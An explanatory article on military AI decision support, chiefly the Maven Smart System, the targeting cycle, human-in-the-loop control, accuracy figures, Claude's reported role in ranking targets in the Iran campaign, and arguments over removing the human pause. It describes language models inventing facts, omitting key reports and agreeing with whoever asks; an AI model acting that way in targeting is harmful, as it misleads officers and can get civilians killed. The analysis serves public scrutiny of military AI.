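# Military AI decision support and the question of when machines should act without human hesitation

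## What military decision support is, and what a human pause does

Military decision support is software that helps armed forces decide what to do. In targeting, it searches sensor feeds and intelligence files for possible targets and proposes them to a person, who may accept or reject each one. An early example was SAGE, the American air-defence system of the late 1950s. It turned radar reports into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences could intercept them, and the operators then gave the orders, according to a history by the think tank CNAS (2021). Current systems process many more kinds of data, including video, satellite images and telephone data.

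A decision support system may show an officer a lorry at a crossroads and label it a probable rocket launcher. In a planned campaign, the officer may have hours or days to decide whether to agree. If rockets are already landing on a nearby town, the officer may have only seconds. The pause is the time in which a person can doubt, check, refuse or call off an attack, and much of the debate calls it hesitation. Whether a machine should ever act without it depends on what the officer could do with that time and what harm the rockets could cause during it.

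Armed forces want the software largely for its speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which a US Army corps used Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. Both claims can be true, but they don't establish how long the person making the final decision gets, or how much that person knows about the target.

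### Advice and weapons

Decision-support systems have no authoritative definition, but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that scholars and institutions agree on what these systems do. They produce assessments, predictions or recommendations for people and apply no force themselves, so at least one human decision separates their output from a strike. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The directive also defines an intermediate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

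Israel's Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, is a decision-support system. According to press accounts that Sari cites, it compares telephone, image and location data, for example to check whether a suspicious phone number is linked to a particular address, before alerting an analyst.

A Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The drone appears to have been an autonomous weapon. Outlook India (2026), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that software on board then picked the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and investigators who examined the wreckage reached that conclusion, but Russia has not publicly confirmed it. People still partly selected the target, since they chose the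 petrol station.

*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that an autonomous weapon's misidentification leads directly to harm, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if its users act on it. How much protection this gives depends on how well the users catch errors. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors lets through one mistaken strike per hundred proposals. A reviewer who approves everything lets through ten, as many as a weapon running the same software with no reviewer.

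The difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon can be small, as it is with Bullfrog, a machine gun the US Marine Corps has chosen for shooting down drones. TechSpot reports that the gun can detect, identify and track targets on its own, but an operator must give the command to fire. The operator is making a decision as long as they look at each target and sometimes decline. If they press the button at every prompt, Bullfrog still counts as a weapon under human command, but it hits the same targets an autonomous version would have hit, a moment later. Sari notes more generally that automation can narrow an operator's choice to "one of confirmation". SAGE went beyond decision support in a different way, because in later years it could send its updates directly to the units doing the shooting, with no person in between.

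Diplomats have faced the same difficulty. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, choose and attack a target, and kill people in doing so, without a human operator stepping in. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair counted a formation that the attackers themselves have picked out as a specific group of targets, but not a class of objects from which the system chooses, and a weapon that chooses from such a class still fits the description.

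The wording may cover more than its drafters intended. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because its output may feed one. Much decision-support software would then count as both decision support and part of an autonomous weapon. States have not settled this. In November the treaty's members agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report.

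### The targeting cycle

Most of this diplomacy concerns the weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that the advisory software has received comparatively little attention. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), most current use of this software comes well before firing, in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. Understanding what the software changes there requires knowing the steps involved.

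The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it up differently, but seven steps are enough to describe it. The table shows each step for the lorry at the crossroads.

| Step | What happens | Where a person can pause |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An analyst or a program notices the lorry leaving a depot. | The analyst can ask why this lorry stands out from the others on the road. |
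| Identify | Analysts or software classify it as a rocket launcher. | Someone can ask for a second source, or for an innocent explanation of its shape and route. |
| Track | A drone follows it, so that nobody confuses it with another vehicle. | The crew can report that they lost sight of it for two minutes and go back to identification. |
| Choose a weapon | Planners match a munition to the lorry and estimate the danger to people nearby. | A planner can propose a smaller munition, or a later strike on an empty stretch of road. |
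| Approve | A commander authorises the attack. | The commander can refuse, or attach conditions. |
| Strike | A crew confirms that the vehicle in view is the approved one, and fires. | The crew can hold fire and, with some weapons, divert or abort after launch. |
| Assess | Analysts establish what the weapon hit and whom it harmed. | It is too late for this lorry, but a mistake found here can stop the next strike that rests on the same kind of evidence. |

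NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, has two routes through the cycle. One, deliberate targeting, is for targets that planners know about in advance. The alliance's governing council first defines which sets of targets may enter the process. Staff then describe each candidate, assess its significance and check the quality of the intelligence. Reviewers formally determine whether the candidate is a lawful military objective under the law of war and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Candidates that pass go onto further lists, some of them restricted, and commanders rank and approve those they want to strike. Before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list, a step called positive identification.

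Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear unexpectedly, such as a launcher. It applies the same criteria through a shorter, less formal process, and staff may know less about the target when they strike it.

On either route, many people contribute to the choice of a target, and the commander who approves it relies on their earlier checks. Software can therefore remove pauses without changing the approval step. Suppose a program picks out a lorry, matches it to a profile and ranks it above forty others. The commander still approves the target, but there is no longer an analyst to ask why this lorry stood out. Sari reports that armed forces now apply automated tools at every stage of the cycle, though no existing system covers all of it. Judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible has proved harder to automate than detecting objects or matching profiles.

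The ICRC stresses that three rules of war apply to every use of force, with or without AI. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying beforehand that the target is lawful. If doubt about a person's status remains, they must treat that person as a civilian.

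Verification has to come first because, as Sari explains, the proportionality question arises only for a lawful target. An answer can also go out of date, since a bus may pull up beside the lorry after the commander has approved the strike. Proportionality is also the hardest rule to reduce to a score. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but someone has to judge whether their deaths would be excessive. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models can crowd out that judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names several causes, including opaque software and automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Both works argue that there is a risk, but finding out how often it occurs takes experiments and evidence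 from actual wars.

### Four things that "hesitation" covers

If the officer has looked at the lorry for ninety seconds without approving the strike, a colleague who only timed the delay could not tell the reason for it.

The officer may be pausing to gather evidence, for example by waiting for a second drone to provide a better view. The wait is useful only if that view can arrive in time and could change the decision.

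Or the officer may be sure that the lorry is a launcher and still be reluctant to kill the two people in the cab. More data will not remove this moral reluctance, because it does not come from uncertainty. The reluctance may lead the officer to look for another option, such as striking after the crew has walked away. It may also leave the launcher free to fire and harm people in the town.

A third officer has concluded that the strike would be unlawful and is refusing the order. Refusal can be quick, but it requires the authority to say no and enough knowledge of the target to see a reason for refusing. Someone who sees only a coloured box and a percentage may never find that reason, however much time they have.

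The last possibility is that the officer has six other alerts open, two maps that disagree, and no clear idea which vehicle the question is about. Nobody defends delay from confusion or overload for its own sake, because it uses up time without protecting the people in the cab. An overwhelmed officer may just as easily approve the wrong strike as miss the right one.

The best argument for decision-support software is that it reduces this kind of delay. If staff needed two hours to collate reports on the lorry and a program does it in one minute, the commander has gained 119 minutes. Everyone involved can still gather evidence, feel reluctance and keep the right to refuse. The commander could use the time to look more closely at the lorry or to examine a hundred more lorries, and that choice belongs to the commander and whoever sets the commander's targets. CSET expects that such tools could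 speed up military staff work while preserving its quality and the human judgement in it. However, its case studies cover ammunition supply and the planning of air sorties, where someone usually has a chance to correct a wrong suggestion before anyone dies.

The four are harder to separate in practice than in argument. A ten-second limit on approvals reduces all of them, especially the search for evidence, which takes the most time. Confusion can also alert an officer to a problem. The two maps may disagree because one is out of date, and a program that merges them into a single clean picture removes both the confusion and the officer's reason to check. A designer who wants to remove only the confusion has to keep the disagreement visible.

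### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually sort systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual strike, so people must do any doubting and checking before they activate the system, when they decide where it may search, for how long and for what. Outlook India cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on the system's design, how its users deploy it and whether an operator can intervene before the attack.

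The labels are a poor measure of human control because they give the person's position but leave out their time, knowledge and power. An officer in the loop who has four seconds and sees only a coloured box has less control than a supervisor on the loop who has ten minutes, a live picture and a working abort switch. A weapon with nobody in the loop that operates over open sea and can recognise only incoming missiles may leave less to chance than a human approving strikes in a crowded city from a list. The labels also describe only the end of the cycle, so a strike can count as having a human in the loop even if software found, identified and ranked the target.

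This is why many governments and campaigners ask for meaningful human control, meaning that people keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. United States policy instead calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, a standard that does not require a person to approve each attack. Both standards cover more than whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, which can change during a single flight. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, its supervisor can no longer stop it. If the drone can continue and choose a target without the link, the supervisor who was on the loop at launch is out of it by the time of the strike.

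## How software turns sensor data into a proposed target

By the time a proposed target reaches a commander, software may have found it, labelled it, placed it on a map and ranked it against others. The best-documented system that does this is the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon keeps many details of the system secret, and most public knowledge comes from defence officials, from Palantir, which builds it, and from the journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on the programme in 2026. Officials and Palantir have reasons to praise the system, so their performance figures need more scrutiny than their descriptions of how it works.

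### From drone video to a shared map

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes drones in Iraq and Afghanistan that filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, chose a narrow first task, which was to train computer vision software to label people and vehicles in drone video.

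The software reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia within months, in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that takes the date from Manson. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Cukor wanted more than labelled video. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, describes his idea as a kind of Google Earth for war, in which an officer would click on a white dot on a digital map, take its coordinates and aim a weapon at it.

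That map became the Maven Smart System. Maven's recognition software is a separate product that supplies one of the system's many feeds, although people often call both Maven.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. General John Cogbill of the corps said the original aim was to take in data, identify potential targets and pass them digitally to a "shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). In the first exercise, this took more than 12 hours. In 2022 the corps began using the system to help Ukraine. Manson told Bateman that the recognition software at first performed badly with snow and with tanks, and that American staff had technology companies retrain it overnight on new satellite images. On one day that year, Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's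 book.

The platform has since spread across the American armed forces. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). That saves a lot of work, but it may also leave an officer who doubts something on Maven's map with fewer separate systems to check it against.

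### Eight steps from sensor to strike

The table lists each step's inputs and outputs. Staff may repeat steps or do some in a different order.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents | Records in a common format, with a place and a time |
| Recognise | Images and video | Boxes around objects, each with a label such as "rocket launcher" |
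| Combine | Labelled boxes, signals, written reports, positions of friendly forces | One entry per object on a shared map |
| Validate | A label and the image behind it | A label that an analyst has confirmed, corrected or rejected |
| Rank | Validated entries and the commander's priorities | An ordered list of candidate targets |
| Match | A candidate, and the location, fuel and weapons of available units | A ranked list of ways to strike it |
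| Approve | The candidate, the proposed weapon, any estimate of civilian harm | An order to strike, or a refusal |
| Assess | Images from after the strike | A record of what the weapon hit |

In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, collected data from 179 sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Many sensors use their own data formats, so the platform has to convert their output before anyone can compare it. A sensor can report the wrong position, or a record can be out of date. An old record looks the same as a new one on a map unless the map shows its age. Military Times relays a CNN report that Central Command took the coordinates for its strike on a school in Minab, Iran, from outdated intelligence.

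To train a recognition model, people draw boxes around tanks, lorries and launchers in a large set of images and label each one. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output closely matches those labels. Given a new image, the model produces a score for each possible label, and the software draws a box (yellow on Maven's screens) around any object whose score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer launchers but mistake more lorries for them, and raising it has the opposite effect. Better training can reduce both kinds of error.

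The score can also mislead people about how reliable the label is. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while showing 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, according to Military Times. An officer who saw "90 per cent" beside a box could not have told from the screen that the program was usually wrong.

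To combine the data, the software or an analyst must work out which records refer to the same object. If a camera shows a lorry at a crossroads and a receiver picks up a militant's phone there a minute later, they may link the phone to the lorry when it was in the car behind. Two reports that repeat the same informant can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. These are general hazards of combining data, and no public evidence shows how often they occur in Maven. The old method had other hazards, since analysts consulted disconnected terminals and sometimes worked from printouts. Cukor estimated that gathering the data took 97 per cent of their time, leaving 3 per cent for analysis.

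An analyst then checks the label against the image. CSIS says the platform makes this quick and easy, which is useful if most labels are obviously right or wrong. But a correct label doesn't make something a lawful target. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi recounts that the strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software had still correctly detected a vehicle, but someone needed to find out who was in it.

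The software ranks the candidates, but no detailed public account explains how Maven weighs them. Users may confuse importance with certainty. A building that might be a headquarters can rank above a vehicle that is definitely a launcher, because a headquarters would matter more if the label were right. A commander working down the list would consider the doubtful case before the certain one. A launcher hidden from every sensor would not appear on the list.

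To match a target with a weapon, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike. In public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. If those criteria dominate, a nearby aircraft with a large bomb will rank above a distant one with a smaller bomb, even though the smaller bomb would endanger fewer people. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks that AI tools now support. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if it uses old population records, or daytime figures for a strike at night.

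Approval goes through the chain of command, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. One senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Earlier errors may be hard to spot by this point because the officer sees a named object, a rank and a recommended weapon. Errors also accumulate across the steps, and the analyst and commander have to catch them. If collecting, recognising and combining each go right 95 times in 100, and their errors are independent, all three go right only about 86 times in 100.

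After the strike, analysts examine images of the site and the platform stores their assessment. The images can show that a roof has collapsed, but often not who was under it, so analysts may miss civilian deaths. This step also needs staff, and according to Military Times, Politico reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

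### How often the software is right

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. It cited Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Military Times was still citing these figures in 2026. CSIS writes that the platform has, by all accounts, improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't give a newer recognition rate.

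The 60 per cent figure could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 launchers and missed the rest, or that 60 of every 100 labels it assigned were right. Missed launchers can go on firing, and wrong labels can get civilians killed if nobody catches them. The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects a system examines. When almost none of the lorries it examines are real targets, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong labels.

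Even so, software that is less accurate than an analyst can be useful. Suppose an area contains 1,000 launchers, spread evenly across the images, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of those images. If they recognise 84 per cent of the launchers they see, they find 84. Software that examines every image and recognises 60 per cent finds 600. Analysts really are short of time. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. But the launcher example leaves out false alarms, which the same analysts would have to spend time checking.

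Performance also depends heavily on conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it would work better in a large offensive against targets in the open. Soldiers who know the system can sometimes compensate for its weaknesses. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, reports that soldiers noticed recognition getting worse as the weather changed and had developers improve the algorithm. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Both responses depend on noticing the problem, which should be easier in an exercise, where someone knows where the targets are.

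Field results would be better evidence than recognition tests, but they are scarce. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats figures from a version of Shabibi's investigation in The Intercept. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven reached Somalia, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Recorded deaths per strike rose by about a third.

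This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted a requirement of near certainty before strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Still, the figures make it hard to claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

### Twenty people and two thousand

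In a study for CSET, Probasco writes that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many consider the most efficient in American military history. The task was time-critical targeting, which means finding and striking targets that may soon move or disappear.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. Probasco doesn't say who measured either cell's performance, or whether the measure was speed, the number of targets or the share of correct decisions. Probasco set out to explain how the Army developed the software, and considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication.

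Another difference is that the 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that ranges from simulations to live fire against practice targets. The 20 may also not include everyone whose work the cell depended on, since at least 21 companies helped develop the system and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. The comparison is decent evidence that software can remove a lot of clerical work from targeting, but it is no evidence that 20 people make as few mistakes as 2,000. When CSET repeated the claim in 2026, its summary didn't mention that it came from an exercise.

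Army leaders hope to go further. According to Probasco, they want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. That would allow 72 seconds per decision if 20 people divided the decisions equally and did nothing else, or 3.6 seconds if every decision had to pass through one commander.

### What language models add

Computer vision labels objects in images, while a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, works mainly with text. Inside Maven, an analyst can ask it a question in ordinary English instead of searching several databases. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they also help analysts interpret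 an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists several tools built on language models. One analyses documents that users upload, another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Language models also help with the paperwork for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Terrill reports that officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day.

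According to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

Language models make mistakes that are harder to check than a mislabelled object in an image. An analyst can look at the picture inside a yellow box and see a school bus. If a model summarises forty reports and leaves out the one that says the launcher moved yesterday, the summary may still read well, and the analyst has to go back to the reports to find the omission. In the interview with Bateman, Manson lists other known problems, including invented facts and a tendency to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks why a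 building is a good target, rather than whether it is a target at all, may get a list of reasons even if it isn't one. Operators can have a model check its own answer before showing it, but the model may repeat its mistake.

### Claude's role in Iran

At the start of the Iran campaign, the language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role conflict. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets semi-autonomously by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, which draws on The Washington Post, says the military used Claude with Maven to target in real time and to prioritize targets.

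Manson gives language models a smaller role. They "aren't finding the targets" through computer vision, she told Bateman, but they speed up the processes that allow a quick decision. RUSI describes a platform with many tools, each helping with a particular task, and rejects the idea that algorithms turn raw data into a finished, approved target.

The accounts are partly compatible, because finding a target and ranking it are different steps. Computer vision and analysts could have produced a list that Claude then put in order. The accounts differ more over whether Claude ever proposed a target that nobody had listed, and no public evidence settles this. RUSI says it remains unclear how much human oversight there was over the AI functions in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later credited a different model, a government version of xAI's Grok, with helping to strike 2,000 targets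 in the first 96 hours. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

If Claude only ranked targets and drafted documents, it could still have influenced which people died. A ranking affects which candidates a commander considers first, and on a busy day the last ones may get no attention. A military lawyer who has to write the legal case for a strike must look up the facts it depends on, but one who is given a fluent draft can approve it without looking up anything and has to do extra work to object.

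### NATO's Maven and Ukraine's Delta

NATO bought its own version of the platform in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. It combines data in much the same way, but it has to serve many governments that don't share all their intelligence with each other. The American platform can already restrict what each user sees by role and security clearance, a feature that helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. This protects secrets, but an officer may approve a target without access to the report that gave someone else doubts.

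Ukraine's Delta began as a way for troops to share what they knew. Volunteers and the defence ministry developed it. Soldiers can use ordinary laptops and tablets to open its digital map, which shows information from drones, satellites, sensors and human observers. Maven was built because analysts had too much video to watch, so automatic recognition was central to it from the start. Delta depended more on people reporting what they had seen. A soldier can still mark the wrong building, or forget to remove a tank from the map after it has driven away. Ukraine has since added automatic recognition of equipment in drone video, so the two systems have become more alike.

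In 2022, the United States and Ukraine could split the steps of a single attack. American staff used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of information", a term they chose to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Bateman and Manson report that the Ukrainians sometimes responded within seconds of the Americans finding the equipment. At that speed, the Ukrainians would have had little time to verify for themselves an object that the Americans had not yet called a target.

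## Arguments for and against removing the pause

The Ukrainians had good reason to fire within seconds, since a vehicle may drive off soon after someone spots it. Speed is the most common argument for removing the human pause from an attack. Supporters also argue that machines feel no fear or anger, that they are more expendable than soldiers, and that people are too reluctant to fire. Those who would keep the pause argue that soldiers notice things nobody foresaw when writing the rules, that they can refuse an order, and that nobody should be killed unless another person has thought about it first.

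### Speed

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and influential military theorist, described combat as a loop. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what its observations mean), decides and acts. The side that gets through the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting, so the opponent keeps acting on outdated information. The argument for removing the pause adds a second premise, that people are now the slowest part of the loop. If both premises are true, an army that waits for a person to decide will lose to one that doesn't.

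Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes Admiral Cooper as wanting leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react", although he would leave the final decision to a person. A slower attack also gives the enemy more time to shoot down the drone tracking a target, which would force the attackers to find the target again. An article in War on the Rocks describes the argument that a country accepts defeat if it fails to match its rivals' pace. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), lawyers who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, stress in *Out of the Loop* that the United States and its allies have a strong interest in keeping their technological edge.

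Most of the delay in a slow attack comes from planning and coordination rather than anyone's doubts. In past wars in the Middle East, according to Sandboxx, F-16 pilots sometimes circled for hours waiting for an order while staff worked through eight or nine separate systems to find a suitable aircraft, weapon and refuelling tanker. Suppose such an attack took three hours, including two minutes for a commander to check the target. Skipping the check would save only about one per cent of the time. If automation cut everything else to one minute, however, the same check would take up two thirds of the total and look like the obvious thing to cut. The pressure to remove the pause therefore grows as the rest of the process gets faster, even if the pause gets no longer.

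A fast loop also helps only a side that has oriented itself correctly. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical enemy commander in a crowded district, near a major cultural site, who is about to leave for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks that took months to arrange. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a separate policy adviser considers whether it should. Faster software would bring the attacking commander to the second question sooner, but it would not answer it.

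The article accepts that existing reviews can't cope with a thousand strikes a day, which leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. It proposes using AI to argue against each proposed target as well as to find it, rather than concluding that armies should slow down. That might preserve some of the doubt at a higher speed. The argument for speed remains strongest for defence against incoming missiles, which may leave no time for any review, and weakest for strikes on targets such as buildings that will still be there the next day.

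### Fear, anger and revenge

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could fight more humanely than soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts from the premise that soldiers harm civilians partly because they are frightened, angry or grieving. Engineers can build a machine without those emotions. If the machine can also tell civilians from fighters, it could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Arkin argues that even an imperfect machine would save lives if it made fewer wrongful attacks than the people it replaced.

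His main evidence is an anonymous US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels, and losing a member of their team was associated with more ethical violations. Seventeen per cent of all respondents agreed that troops should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent.

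These answers support the premise about anger well. They are much weaker evidence about killing, because the 10 per cent figure doesn't include it, and the survey did not compare soldiers with machines. Arkin's system was a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. He also said that distinguishing fighters from civilians was still an unsolved problem, and the argument depends on solving it.

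Machines lack compassion as well as anger. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that autonomous weapons would remove protections for civilians that go beyond the law, including a soldier's reluctance to kill. Some soldiers will show more restraint than the law requires without being told to, but a commander who wanted that from a machine would have to specify it in advance.

The people who set up a machine can also build their anger into it. In a 2026 column that Formosa Deportiva reposted, Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, quotes an Israeli soldier who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a comrade who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," the soldier said. Roth answers that people still decided how much evidence to require before the software marked someone as a fighter, and how many mistakes to tolerate. If they make those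 choices in anger, the software will apply them to everyone it examines.

### Machines that can afford to wait

A frightened soldier may shoot at someone he can't identify because waiting could be fatal. An army can order a robot to wait and accept the risk of losing it. Arkin concludes that machines could hold fire when soldiers would feel they had to shoot. His later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. Robot makers have taken up part of the idea. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* quotes Mike LeBlanc, whose company was in talks to supply humanoid robots to the Israeli army, as saying that the robots' highest purpose could be to spare someone from kicking in a door without knowing whether a gunman was behind it.

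One argument for armed machines is that they can wait longer than soldiers before firing. Suppose a car is 100 metres from a checkpoint and approaching at 10 metres a second. If the soldiers believe a bomb could kill them from 50 metres away, they have five seconds to decide whether to shoot the driver. A robot standing alone has ten seconds, because it can let the car reach the checkpoint without risking a soldier's life. During the extra five seconds, the driver may notice the signal to stop, and the robot's cameras may show children in the back seat.

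Arkin's technical work fits this reading. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes software that checks a robot's planned use of lethal force against a set of constraints. If the plan breaks one, the governor restrains the action, sends the problem back for replanning and warns the operator of a possible ethical violation. It can therefore bring a person back into a decision that the robot was about to carry out alone.

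Arkin also values speed. He lists faster engagement among the military benefits of robots and writes that battle is becoming too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions. The two aims are compatible if the machine fires quickly when the evidence is clear and otherwise waits. To do this, it must estimate accurately how reliable its evidence is, and an overconfident program, like the Air Force's experimental one, would hardly ever wait.

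The case for patience has limits even with a reliable machine. If people are standing near the robot at the checkpoint, waiting endangers them too, and waiting has no benefit when a missile is approaching a town. An army may also decide that its robots are too expensive to lose and program them to shoot early. A drone pilot in another country is already safe, so an army can get much of the benefit while keeping human approval. But safety alone doesn't make people careful. Arkin himself cites reports that blamed remote drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he worries that distance makes killing feel less real.

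### Reluctance to fire

If soldiers hold their fire while the enemy shoots at their comrades, more people on their own side die. A weapon that always fires when it has a target would save some of them. The most famous evidence that soldiers do hold back comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in a Second World War battle fired their weapons, and that the average was about 15 per cent. He attributed this to an inner resistance to killing. Arkin repeats the 15 per cent figure in a list of human failings that includes both this reluctance to fire and atrocities.

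Marshall's figure almost certainly has no sound data behind it. He said it came from group interviews with about 400 rifle companies, although in lectures he raised the number to 603. By his own account each company took two to four days, so 400 would have taken at least 800 days. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, looked for the source of the numbers and found no hint in Marshall's letters that he was collecting statistics, and no calculations in Marshall's surviving notebooks. The assistant who had travelled across Europe with Marshall couldn't remember him asking who had fired. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* quotes Spiller's verdict that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention".

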